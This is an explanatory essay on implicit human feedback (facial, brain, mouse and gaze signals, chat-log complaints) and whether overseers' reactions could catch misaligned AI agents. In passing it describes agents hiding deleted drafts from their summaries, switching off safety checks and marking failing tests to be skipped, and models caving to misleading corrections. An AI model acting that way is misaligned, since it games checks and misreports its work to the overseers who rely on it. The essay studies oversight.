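Even people found the faces hard to read. Six of the researchers tried to rank the objects by watching the participants' faces, with the objects disguised, and only one did reliably better than chance. Smiles were common but had little to do with whether the taxi had gained or lost money, although several earlier systems had counted every smile as praise. Reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 also looked much alike. Ruth's reactions may be even harder to interpret, since she may be reading her email, whereas the participants were watching closely and had money at stake.

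### Brain signals as a reward

Some researchers measure brain activity instead of facial expressions. When a person perceives an error, the brain's electrical activity changes in a way that electrodes on the scalp can record, using a technique called EEG. This change is called an error-related potential. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) explains that these responses are appealing because people produce them automatically, without interrupting what they are doing. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used error-related potentials to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability *p* that a brain recording contained an error response, and the arm received a reward of 1 − *p* on top of its ordinary rewards for success and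 penalties for collisions. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It never succeeded with the ordinary rewards alone, and succeeded in 54% of attempts with a detailed reward designed by hand.

The decoder was typically right 70% to 90% of the time, which suggests that a fairly noisy signal can still be useful for training. But the recordings came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a real robot, and Kim replayed them during the simulation. The result therefore shows that an arm can learn from imperfect readings of brain activity, but not that people would have noticed this arm's mistakes. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), another experiment with a robot arm, brain feedback sped up learning, but whether the arm succeeded more often than it did with basic rewards depended on how much weight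 the brain signal received.

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to judge AI-generated images. The research was partly meant to help users who can't easily speak or type. The best EEG decoder could tell whether someone was satisfied with an image about 81% of the time. When it detected dissatisfaction, a language model criticized the image, rewrote the prompt and had another image made. The system used each reaction only to improve that one result and didn't retrain the model. The decoder also had a relatively easy task, because the researchers asked for each judgement twice and dropped the images on which people changed their minds. This procedure would remove mixed feelings like Ruth's "fine, go ahead".

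Reactions are harder still to decode during conversation. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on the brain activity of two people who watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target. The decoders recognized wrong jumps with 64% and 67% accuracy. The researchers then applied them while an AI spoke sentences with expected or odd endings, such as soup that tasted of mould. The decoders' output rose and fell continuously instead of responding to particular events. It did the same on the original cursor recordings, so the researchers did not try to measure the decoders' accuracy in conversation. It is less clear when a listener starts to disagree with a sentence than when a cursor jumps.

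### Mouse paths over two answers

Ruth probably won't wear an EEG cap to tidy a folder, but she already uses a mouse. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mouse movements and gaze reveal which chatbot answer someone prefers. The paper cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users press thumbs up or thumbs down, so these signals, if usable, would provide far more data.

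The dataset covers 1,336 questions from 59 crowd workers, who chose Wikipedia topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions about each. For 695 of the questions, two language models answered side by side and the worker marked which answer was better. For the other 641, only one model answered. About ten times a second, a website recorded the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate which character in the text they were looking at.

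The researchers turned these recordings into features, which are numbers that a prediction model can use. The main features were how long the gaze or mouse stayed on each answer, how far into the answer it got, and how the two answers compared on these measures. Other features were the average position of the gaze or mouse during each twentieth of the session, and the lengths of the question and answers. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the worker's choice.

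The table shows how well different models predicted choices between two answers, and how much language models improved after training on those predictions. The language model GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Choices predicted correctly | Improvement after training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and text lengths | 61% | 0.11 |
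| Mouse and text lengths | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse, gaze and text lengths | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own stated choices | Not applicable | 0.11 |

Predicting the workers' choices from text alone was little better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read both answers but had no training on the workers' choices, predicted 53% correctly. The answers came from capable models and rarely contained mistakes that were obvious to someone new to the topic, so the choice was often a matter of taste.

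The 64% accuracy is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the questions, including those they later used for testing. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. Some features also cover the time when workers were marking their choice, so the mouse's path may partly reflect the click itself.

### Why the mouse did better than the eyes

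The mouse was useful mainly because workers had to scroll. Long answers did not fit in their boxes, so workers had to move the mouse over an answer to scroll through it, which showed which answer they were reading and roughly how far they had got. With short answers, the mouse could sit anywhere, and its position was only weakly related to where workers were looking. The random forest relied more on gaze for short answers, although a webcam estimates gaze only roughly.

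Models trained on the mouse-based predictions also improved more on long answers (0.43 points) than on short ones (0.22 points). Their answers were about 11% shorter than before this training, so the improvement didn't come from writing more, which often wins higher scores from both people and AI judges.

Ordinary reward models often rely heavily on an answer's length, because people tend to prefer longer answers. Length also helped predict preferences here, but much less than how people read. Workers usually preferred the answer they had read further into, though reading further made little difference once they had read most of it.

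Better predictions did not always lead to better training. Adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy by about one percentage point but almost halved the improvement from training. Chang and colleagues suspect that the combined model had picked up noise in the gaze data. The final improvement of 0.35 therefore came from the mouse data alone, although the paper's title names the eyes alongside the mouse.

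Training on the workers' own choices also helped surprisingly little, given that the random forest had learned to predict those same choices. The comparison is not quite fair, because the forest gives a confidence level with each prediction, so the training method could give more weight to the confident ones. The workers' choices came without any measure of confidence, so the researchers trained on them in a different way. Some of the gap might have disappeared if the workers had also said how strongly they preferred an answer.

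### From scrolling to a training pair

Suppose Ruth asks two chatbots how an annual report should explain a fall in donations. The left answer has 2,000 characters and the right one has 1,800. She spends 30 seconds on the left answer and scrolls to the end. Then she spends nine seconds on the right one, stops at character 600, and goes back to typing without rating either.

The website calculates that she got through 100% of the left answer and 33% of the right one, and spent 21 seconds longer on the left. Each tree in the random forest applies a few tests, such as whether the difference in time was more than ten seconds, and estimates the probability that she preferred the left answer. If the trees' average is 70%, the system stores her question with the left answer marked "chosen" and the right one marked "rejected".

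That record is a training pair. Chang and colleagues used a version of direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the language model on such pairs directly. In its basic form, DPO adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ(0.1 × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]).

π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before DPO. σ turns the number in its brackets into a probability, using the same formula that reward models apply to a difference in scores. At first the two ratios are equal, so σ gives 50%. Training then makes the left answer more likely relative to the right one. Both answers can become less likely while this happens, so the researchers added a term that favours the chosen answer itself.

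Ruth may have spent nine seconds on the right-hand answer because she disliked it, because she had already found what she needed in the left-hand one, or because her phone rang. She may have spent longer on the left-hand answer because it was confusing. With many pairs, accidents like the phone call should partly cancel out, but if people in general linger over confusing answers, collecting more data would not remove that bias.

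This method also can't judge an answer that nobody has read. The random forest needs a person's reading behaviour as input, so to train on a model's new answers, developers must first record people reading them. A reward model that uses only text can score new answers much faster because nobody has to read them first.

### Recorded and simulated gaze

One way around this problem is to simulate the reader. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) predicted people's eye movements instead of recording them. Their method, GazeReward, uses two existing models trained on eye-tracking data to predict how people read a text, for instance how long they look at each word. They fed these predictions into a reward model together with the text, and tested it on two public collections of preferences.

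Some of the same researchers then recorded real gaze. For Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues' *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), 24 people in an eye-tracking laboratory read and rated pairs of chatbot answers, one answer at a time, then picked the better answer in each pair.

| Work | Source of the signal | Accuracy with text alone | Accuracy with the signal added | Used to train a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
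| Chang and colleagues | Recorded mouse movements and webcam gaze | 55% | 64% | Yes |
| GazeReward, first collection | Simulated gaze | About 66% | 70–71.5% | No |
| GazeReward, second collection | Simulated gaze | 53–55% | 59–62% | No |
| OASST-ETC | Gaze recorded in a laboratory | Not tested | Not tested | No |

The GazeReward figures are for the best way of adding gaze to each of three language models, so a typical gain was smaller. The gain also isn't evidence that people's eyes reveal what they think of an answer. Simulated gaze can be produced for any new answer, but it is calculated from text the reward model already has, so it would be the same whether Ruth liked the answer or not. It may help because it adds general knowledge about reading, such as which words slow people down, that the reward model would otherwise have to learn from a few thousand examples.

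In the OASST-ETC recordings, people spent longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones, but the difference was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Simulated gaze for the same answers showed a weaker version of this pattern, and no reliable difference for pairs where all three readers had agreed. OASST-ETC took its "preferred" and "rejected" labels from the original dataset, so it compared these readers' gaze with other people's preferences, which could have weakened the relationship.

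This result can be consistent with that of Chang and colleagues, whose workers spent more time on the answers they liked, because the two experiments measured different things. Time per word increases when a text is hard to follow, while total time increases when someone keeps reading. The preferred answers in OASST-ETC were also much longer, so people could spend less time on each word and still spend more time on the whole answer. A system that treated longer looking as a sign of liking would go wrong in one direction or the other, depending on which time it measured.

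### Preferring an answer and finding its mistake

A signal that predicts which answer a reader prefers may not reveal errors in that answer. Chang and colleagues chose topics that workers had heard of but probably didn't know well. If Ruth doesn't know the accounting rules for donations, she may read to the end of a fluent answer that gets them wrong, and the resulting training pair would make the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

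In a small human evaluation from the same study, crowd workers compared one model's answers to 30 questions before and after training with mouse and gaze data. They also searched the web to verify a claim from each answer. They rated the answers after training as better overall and more relevant. Those answers also scored slightly higher for factual accuracy, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

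*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-generated text containing some false content. The recordings showed a different response to false words when the reader recognized them as false, but not when the reader missed them because they were fluent and plausible. The experiment doesn't support the hope that people unconsciously register errors they fail to notice, though the electrodes may have missed a weaker response, and each person saw relatively few false words.

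This problem did not arise in the taxi game because observers knew the value of every object and saw every collision. None of the experiments with faces, mouse paths or brain signals described here included an agent that pursued a hidden aim or concealed what it had done, so they did not measure how often an overseer's reactions would reveal misaligned behaviour.

Implicit feedback could still recover judgements that people make but never report. If Ruth is comparing two answers and notices a wrong figure in one, she may scroll away without clicking the thumbs-down button. Mouse tracking would show that she left early, but not why. A system trained only to predict preferences could not distinguish leaving over a false figure from leaving over a dull opening paragraph. It could learn the difference only from examples in which someone had checked the facts.

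## How much correction survives in what people type?

Cameras, mouse tracking and electrodes pick up reactions that people don't put into words. A chat log holds only what Ruth typed, when she typed it and what the AI wrote back, but it may still show some of her displeasure. She might repeat her request, answer in one word or swear. AI companies already have such logs, so reading them would need no new equipment.

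### Ratings and other traces

The estimate Chang and colleagues cited, that 1% to 3% of users give ratings, comes from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which did not measure it itself. *DRIFT* adds that the people who do rate answers often hold extreme opinions. Figures from two companies' logs are lower, partly because they count messages or sessions instead of users. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that software developers at Google rated about 0.6% of their exchanges with a coding assistant. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant made by Tencent.

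The same 40,000 sessions contained far more traces of other kinds. Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrasings, 199 complaints and 187 dismissals. They also counted 756 "skims", in which the user replied too soon to have read the answer properly. A reply counted as a skim if it came within 30 seconds and within 0.15 seconds per character of the answer, or 15 seconds for a 100-character answer. Skims are the closest thing in a chat log to an unintentional signal, because people don't usually reply quickly in order to tell the AI something.

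Software found the repeats and rephrasings by comparing each message with the one before, and a language model then checked them. Some probably came from satisfied users, since every kind of trace can have a cause other than dissatisfaction. Most of the examples in the table come from conversations quoted by Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, or in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026).

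| Trace | Example | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request | "10 more", then "5 more" | The user liked the first ten |
| Rephrasing | "Isnt there other way to delete it" | The user is comparing methods |
| Curt reply | "SHORTER" | The user always writes like this |
| Complaint or swearing | "thats still wrong" | The user is mistaken |
| Changed topic | After advice about a search function, the user pastes in a line of code | It is the next step in the same job |
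| Edit | A developer deletes code that an agent wrote | The plan has changed |
| Abandoned session | The user sends nothing more | The answer was good enough |

Complaints are the easiest to interpret. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, messages like "thats still wrong" were among the strongest predictors that people would stop engaging with ChatGPT. But a correction can also be polite. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) prompted a language model to spot pushback against coding agents, and to count a question as a correction if it expressed doubt about a choice the agent had made. The model was instructed to consider what the agent had just done and not to rely on tone alone.

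### "SHORTER"

To test whether messages reveal dissatisfaction, researchers need to know how the users felt. Saito and colleagues used conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them. In the English set of 107 conversations, 147 of the 824 user messages (17.8%) came straight after a marked response. The researchers tested whether software could pick out those 147 messages.

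They scored each detector by a measure commonly called average precision, which depends on how the detector ranks the messages from most to least suspicious. Suppose two of ten messages come from dissatisfied users, and the detector ranks those two second and fifth. One of the top two messages is then from a dissatisfied user (50%), as are two of the top five (40%). The average precision is the mean of those percentages, 45%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a long list in random order scores about the same as the share of messages from dissatisfied users, which is 17.8% in this data.

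The best detectors scored about 33%, which is clearly better than chance. But an agent that stopped to ask about every message they flagged would mostly be asking people who were satisfied.

Two very different detectors reached this score. A small language model trained on labelled examples scored 33.1% from the user's message alone and did no better when also given the previous one. An anomaly detector, which converts texts into lists of numbers and flags those unlike their nearest neighbours, scored only 20.0% from the message alone but 32.8% when also given the user's previous message.

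An example from Saito and colleagues shows why the previous message can help reveal dissatisfaction. A user asked, in capitals, for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop. ChatGPT wrote one, and the user replied "SHORTER". By itself, the word could be part of any editing job, but after the request it suggests that the bio wasn't what the user wanted. The earlier message also shows that the capitals mean little, because the user had typed the request in capitals too. Dissatisfied messages that became easier to detect with this context averaged 10 words, compared with 28 for those that stood out without it. They also differed more in style from the user's previous message. Detectors of robot errors similarly did better once they had learned how a particular person reacts.

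A method that looks for change will miss people who express dissatisfaction by repeating themselves. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, was dissatisfied with the answer, and asked for "5 more". The anomaly detector gave the second request a low score because it was so similar to the first, although the trained detectors flagged it.

The trained language model's 33.1% is also weaker evidence about users' messages than it seems, because the same model scored 32.0% when it saw only ChatGPT's response. It may have learned mainly which answers disappoint people, and very little about how people show disappointment. But GPT-5.1, which had no training on the task, scored higher with the user's message (25.9%) than with the response (20.3%).

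Using the previous message may not improve the anomaly detector in other languages. The improvement did not clearly appear in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, though those sets had only 6 to 26 conversations each. One Japanese user corrected ChatGPT about which television programme they meant, but hadn't marked its answer as dissatisfying. People also don't always express dissatisfaction in their next message, so no detector that reads only those messages could score 100%.

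### Sounding annoyed and being annoyed

Nam and colleagues took a simpler approach with the Google developers. They used a language model to rate the tone of every message that followed an answer, on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The data covered 372 people and about 36,000 messages over nine weeks in 2025. About 7% of the messages were negative and 1% were positive. Together, these messages were 13 times as common as ratings. The model at first wrongly classified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step that separated the developer's own words from the pasted text.

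Two of the researchers then read 50 messages from each category in context. The model's label matched theirs 75% of the time overall and 85% of the time for negative messages. These figures aren't directly comparable with the much lower 33% in the ChatGPT study, mainly because the researchers were checking different things. Nam and colleagues asked whether a message reads as annoyed, while Saito and colleagues asked whether its writer was dissatisfied. The model and a human reader could both label Ruth's reluctant "fine, go ahead" as neutral and both be wrong about how she felt. About three-quarters of the Google messages were labeled neutral, but we don't know how many of their writers were content.

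In the 32 cases where a message was positive or negative in tone and the developer had also rated the answer, the tone tended to match the rating. Developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next (correlation 0.15). Negative conversations lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones, so conversation length might help identify people who are struggling but stay polite.

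### Training on complaints

AI companies could also use typed corrections to train models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts the feedback in two public collections of chats into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out, as in "Could you label y-axis in this plot?"

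Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations, and found feedback in more than half of those messages. Many of the conversations came from an earlier collection of examples of feedback, so the true rate is probably lower. Wang and colleagues describe a set of 88,920 conversations, in which GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. However, automatic methods can miss a lot of feedback. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label the conversations they had read themselves, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback.

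Praise was a poor guide. In one of the collections, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its own rules. Users praised the model when it complied, so a company that trained on praise without checking what it was for would reward the model for breaking its rules.

Complaints helped on some tests and hurt on others. Liu and colleagues took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model write replacements, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the replacements from each of two collections, which gave four comparisons. Including the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, in three of the four comparisons, but lowered scores on WildBench, which uses longer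 and more detailed requests, in all four. With one collection, Vicuna's MT-Bench score rose from 6.4 to 6.9 while its WildBench score fell from 28 to 23.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely. A complaint also reflects what one person wanted on one occasion. If the model learns from "SHORTER" to write shorter bios for everybody, its bio will be too short for the next person who wants a paragraph.

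Wang and colleagues had more success by using the disliked answers as examples to avoid. In each training pair, the rejected answer was one a real user had complained about, and the chosen answer was a new one the model wrote after seeing the complaint. A model with 14 billion parameters improved from 55.1 to 58.4 on WildBench, though these scores aren't comparable with Vicuna's because the scoring was different. It also did better than a version trained with rejected answers that came from the model itself. Complaints may be more reliable as evidence that an answer failed than as instructions for writing a better one.

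### "Are you sure?"

A correction helps only if the AI responds to it sensibly. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five language models about 5,100 school-style maths problems and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. Half of the problems had no solution. In one of these, Faye had arranged her crayons in 16 rows of −6, and the question was how many she had.

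The researchers used three scripted challenges. The first, "Are you sure?", is perhaps the closest typed equivalent of a raised eyebrow, because it expresses doubt without identifying the error. In the second, they asked whether the model was sure its particular answer was correct. The third, "Shouldn't it be 36?", was deliberately misleading, since 36 was never the solution.

| Model | Kept a correct answer (solvable problems) | Corrected a wrong answer (solvable problems) | Increase in answers of 36 after the misleading challenge (unsolvable problems) |
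|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% | Almost none |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% | 17-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% | About 200-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 57–69% | 62–70% | 54-fold |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | Up to 62% | 44-fold |

An overseer wants a model to keep its correct answers and change its wrong ones. GPT-4o hardly ever changed either, so corrections had little effect on it, whether they were right or wrong. The DeepSeek model fixed most of its mistakes but also abandoned about a third or more of its correct answers. Claude was steady on solvable problems but very suggestible on unsolvable ones, answering "36" to 1,127 of 2,600 problems after the misleading challenge.

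GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Claude got only 2% to 3% of the solvable problems wrong, so their correction rates are based on roughly 50 to 75 problems each. All five models are also old, and newer ones may respond differently. But "Are you sure?" still contains no information about the error. A model can respond well only by checking its work, and one that has simply learned to agree or to insist will look reliable in half of the cases.

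An agent should treat corrections about meaning differently from corrections about facts. Ruth can be wrong about a sum, but she knows better than anyone which drafts she meant to keep, so the agent should accept "I meant the duplicates" and check "Shouldn't it be 36?" The maths experiment tested only corrections about facts.

Developers often object to an agent's work in coding sessions, but the logs seldom show the outcome. Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 9.3% of the episodes in which a developer had objected. The true rate is probably higher, because people report failures more often than they confirm that something now works. Of the visible resolutions, 91.5% came from the agent after the developer pushed back and 3% from the agent correcting itself. In the rest, the developer took over. Typed correction clearly gets results, but some agents kept breaking explicit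 rules after repeated objections, for instance by asking for confirmation when the developer had told them not to.

Ordinary chatbots can also respond badly to a complaint. Hong and colleagues had 26 models reply to 500 real complaints, and even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a satisfactory reply only 12.8% of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because the judge was another model, trained on users' likes and dislikes, which agreed with 77% of real ratings. Nearly half of the replies relied mainly on an apology, and fewer than 4% went straight to fixing the problem. In a sample of 2,000 complaints from the original logs, more than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor reply, so the complaint was the last correction the AI received.

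### Unanswered questions between people

People who communicate by text ignore each other's requests for repair too. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 conversations from a public chat channel where volunteers helped strangers with Ubuntu, a computer operating system. In 61% of them, the two people at some point had different ideas of what they both knew and had to stop and sort it out, which the researchers call friction.

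They examined 152 instances of friction more closely, in 70 conversations. In 111 of them, somebody explicitly asked for repair, for instance by saying that they didn't understand. About a quarter of these requests went unanswered. The share was 30.6% (11 of 36) in conversations that made no progress and 22.7% (17 of 75) in the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the other 41 instances, nobody asked for repair, so an observer would have had to work out that something was wrong. In one conversation, a volunteer recommended a program called nmap. The other person, wanting to know how to use it, asked "how about nmap?" The volunteer took this for a suggestion and replied "yeah, i said nmap". If they had been sitting together, a puzzled look might have exposed the misunderstanding one turn earlier.

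GPT-4o missed this exchange when the researchers asked it to find the friction. It did better when someone had explicitly asked for repair, and worse later in a conversation, when it had more to keep track of. A stronger model might catch more of these cases, since the clue is in the words.

### Reactions that never reach the chat

Reading a chat log more carefully can't recover a reaction that the person didn't type. Baumann and colleagues report that, before saving their work, developers deleted about 30% of the code that agents wrote for them. The researchers could see this only because their logging tool compared the agent's code with the final version. A chat log alone often wouldn't have shown the deletions.

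Some faults also look rarer than they are because users' own edits are missing from chats. Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to complain when an agent breaks a rule, but may fix a small bug themselves without mentioning it. When an agent did more than anyone had asked, developers were more likely than usual to say that they had taken over, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse. A company that learned only from chats would undercount the faults that are easiest for users to fix.

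Abandoned sessions are even harder to interpret. In Baumann and colleagues' data, a language model gave the sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100, but the logging tool may have missed sessions that developers gave up on, and nobody knows how many. The researchers calculated that the average would fall to 66 if such sessions made up 10% of the total and scored zero, and to 51 if they made up 30%. A third of the Google developers' conversations also consisted of a single message, so there was no later message to check for a reaction.

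A chat log therefore preserves most of what people deliberately type to correct an AI, and some evidence of dissatisfaction they don't state. We can't tell what fraction of all their reactions this represents, because none of these studies also recorded people's faces, voices and private doubts. A doubt that Ruth dismisses before she starts typing leaves no trace in the log. If she later finds her drafts in the bin, she may drag them back without telling the agent, and the chat would end with the agent's summary, just as it would if she had been pleased.

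## Would overseers' reactions expose misbehaviour that written oversight misses?

If Ruth notices a fault and drags her drafts out of the bin without telling the agent, a camera might still catch her reaction. Her reaction could expose misbehaviour only if four conditions were met. She would have to perceive that something was wrong, react in a way that a camera or microphone could pick up, and leave the problem out of what she typed, since otherwise the agent would learn of it anyway. Software would also have to interpret her reaction correctly.

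### Multiplying the steps

Each step loses some cases, so the number of extra catches is a product:

extra catches = misaligned actions × share noticed × share left untyped × share that shows × share read correctly.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and 20 of them are misaligned. Ruth notices 30% of the 20, or six, and corrects 60% of those in writing, which makes 3.6 catches on average. That leaves 2.4 that she notices but doesn't mention. If 90% of these show on her face and a camera-based detector correctly identifies 70% of those, it adds about 1.5 catches. The other 14 misaligned actions get no reaction because she doesn't notice them.

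At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector will also misread her during 49 of the 980 harmless actions. That is about 32 false alarms for every extra harmful action it catches.

These figures are invented, and the ones for the camera are generous. People reacted to nearly all of the coffee robot's errors, but they could see those errors happen. The baseline detector in the 2025 robot-error competition caught only 40% of a machine's errors when tested on unfamiliar people. The share of misbehaviour that overseers notice matters most, because it limits typed corrections as well as facial ones. The table varies only this share.

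| Share of misaligned actions noticed | Typed catches | Extra catches from the camera | Still missed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 18.3 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 1.5 | 14.9 |
| 60% | 7.2 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 10.8 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

If Ruth notices 30% of the misbehaviour, a camera would add only 2.4 catches, even if her face showed every reaction and a detector read it perfectly. Raising the share she notices to 60% would add 3.6 catches through her typed feedback alone.

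A camera would help most when the agent has misunderstood an instruction, because Ruth, its overseer, may frown at the list of files without typing her doubt. If she sees a visible error, she will probably complain in writing, or a failed test will reveal it. The camera would then mostly give the agent information it was about to get anyway, perhaps a few seconds sooner.

When misaligned behaviour looks acceptable, Ruth usually has nothing to react to, so her reactions can't expose it. Some misaligned behaviour is easier to spot, though. An agent that switches off a safety check may leave a plain record in the log, and Ruth would react if she read it.

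### Python code that looked fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people notice faults that give no sign of failure. The study asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In each set of three tasks, the agent's code was correct in one, silently defective in another and visibly broken in the third. Before handing in their work, participants had to run automatic checks, which they knew covered only basic functions. The silent defects passed these checks, while the visible ones failed them and triggered a comment that pointed out the problem.

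One task was to add up a member's charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and beginners 17%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

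The 39% rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were also short, and several participants said they would have checked more carefully if more had been at stake.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required checks. In 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In 40 cases participants examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these attempts produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants recognized the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. In the other five, they did not realize what the evidence meant. They fixed two more defects by less targeted means.

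Participants noticed about 32 defects and fixed all but four. A system that read their reactions perfectly could have helped with those four at most, while 39 other defects went unnoticed. Ordinary users may leave more problems unmentioned than these participants, whose whole task was to hand in correct code.

### Do people react to faults they miss?

A camera would be much more useful if people reacted to faults they hadn't consciously noticed. Ruth's face or pulse might then signal a problem even when she thought everything was fine.

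Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' gaze with glasses and their heart activity and breathing with a watch. The heart and breathing measures did not differ reliably between correct, silently defective and visibly broken code, or between defects that participants fixed and those they didn't. This is weak evidence against unconscious reactions, because the measures didn't respond to visible failures either, and participants certainly noticed those. The researchers also summarized each measure over a whole task, which could hide a reaction lasting a few seconds. They reported no measurements of facial expressions.

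The gaze analysis compared fixed defects with unfixed ones. Finding an unconscious reaction would have required comparing unnoticed defects with correct code. The result was also inconclusive. Across all participants, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed a defect, but among the 16 who fixed one silent defect and missed another, their eyes settled on more points per minute when they fixed it.

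Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An ordinary log can record these pauses without a camera. They suggest how carefully someone is checking, but they don't reveal a fault the person has missed.

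Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026) tested unconscious reactions more directly in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*. They tracked the eyes of 77 students reading sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication," and asked after each one whether anything was wrong with it. The students rejected only 21.7% of the ungrammatical sentences. When they did reject one, they had spent about three-quarters of a second longer on it and had looked back more often.

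When students missed the error, they spent no longer reading the whole sentence than a correct one. They did slow down by about 20 milliseconds around the verb, but the verb's lower predictability fully explained this. A second experiment with 69 students led to the same conclusion. Most students probably knew the rule, since 20 of the 28 who later saw one of the sentences on paper said it was ungrammatical and explained why. Their knowledge of grammar did not show in their eye movements unless they noticed the error. Brain recordings of people reading false AI-generated text likewise showed no response to the falsehoods they missed.

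Radiology provides the best evidence on the other side. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies of people searching chest images for nodules, small growths that may be an early sign of cancer. In 65% of cases where readers missed a nodule, they had looked at it for more than a second, longer than they spent on most healthy areas. Their performance improved by 16% when they got a second look at an image with feedback based on where their gaze had lingered, so their gaze provided useful information that their first verdict left out.

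The readers hadn't necessarily detected the nodule unconsciously. They may have considered the spot, felt some doubt and wrongly decided that it was harmless. Either way, the finding suggests that it can be worth rechecking a spot that a reader looked at for a long time. But showing people which areas they had already examined didn't help them in six experiments by Drew and Williams (2017), reported in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*. Looking time alone may also be too crude a measure. *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* found that radiologists' tiny eye movements while looking at an abnormality were also linked to whether they detected it.

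Software engineers have tried similar methods. *A Replication Study on Code Comprehension and Expertise using Lightweight Biometric Sensors* (2019) describes earlier work by Müller and Fritz, who used heart, skin and brain measurements to find difficult parts of a program, including low-quality code with bugs. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) mentions a tool that uses heart rate and pupil size to judge how well someone is reviewing code. These measures may work because confusing code strains the reader and also tends to contain bugs, so they may miss an AI's silent defect when the code around it is clean and readable.

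A nodule is also in the image, so a radiologist's eyes can land on it. If Ruth's agent deletes a draft and leaves the deletion out of the summary, her screen shows no trace of it for her eyes to linger on.

### Serious failures may be harder to notice

The example above gave every misaligned action the same 30% chance of being noticed. If people notice serious ones less often, reading their reactions will help least where the harm is greatest. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that people do notice serious ones less often. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find reports of agents behaving in ways their users hadn't expected. The model found 4,367 posts describing at least one such failure, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. One user, for example, asked an agent to make failing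 tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped.

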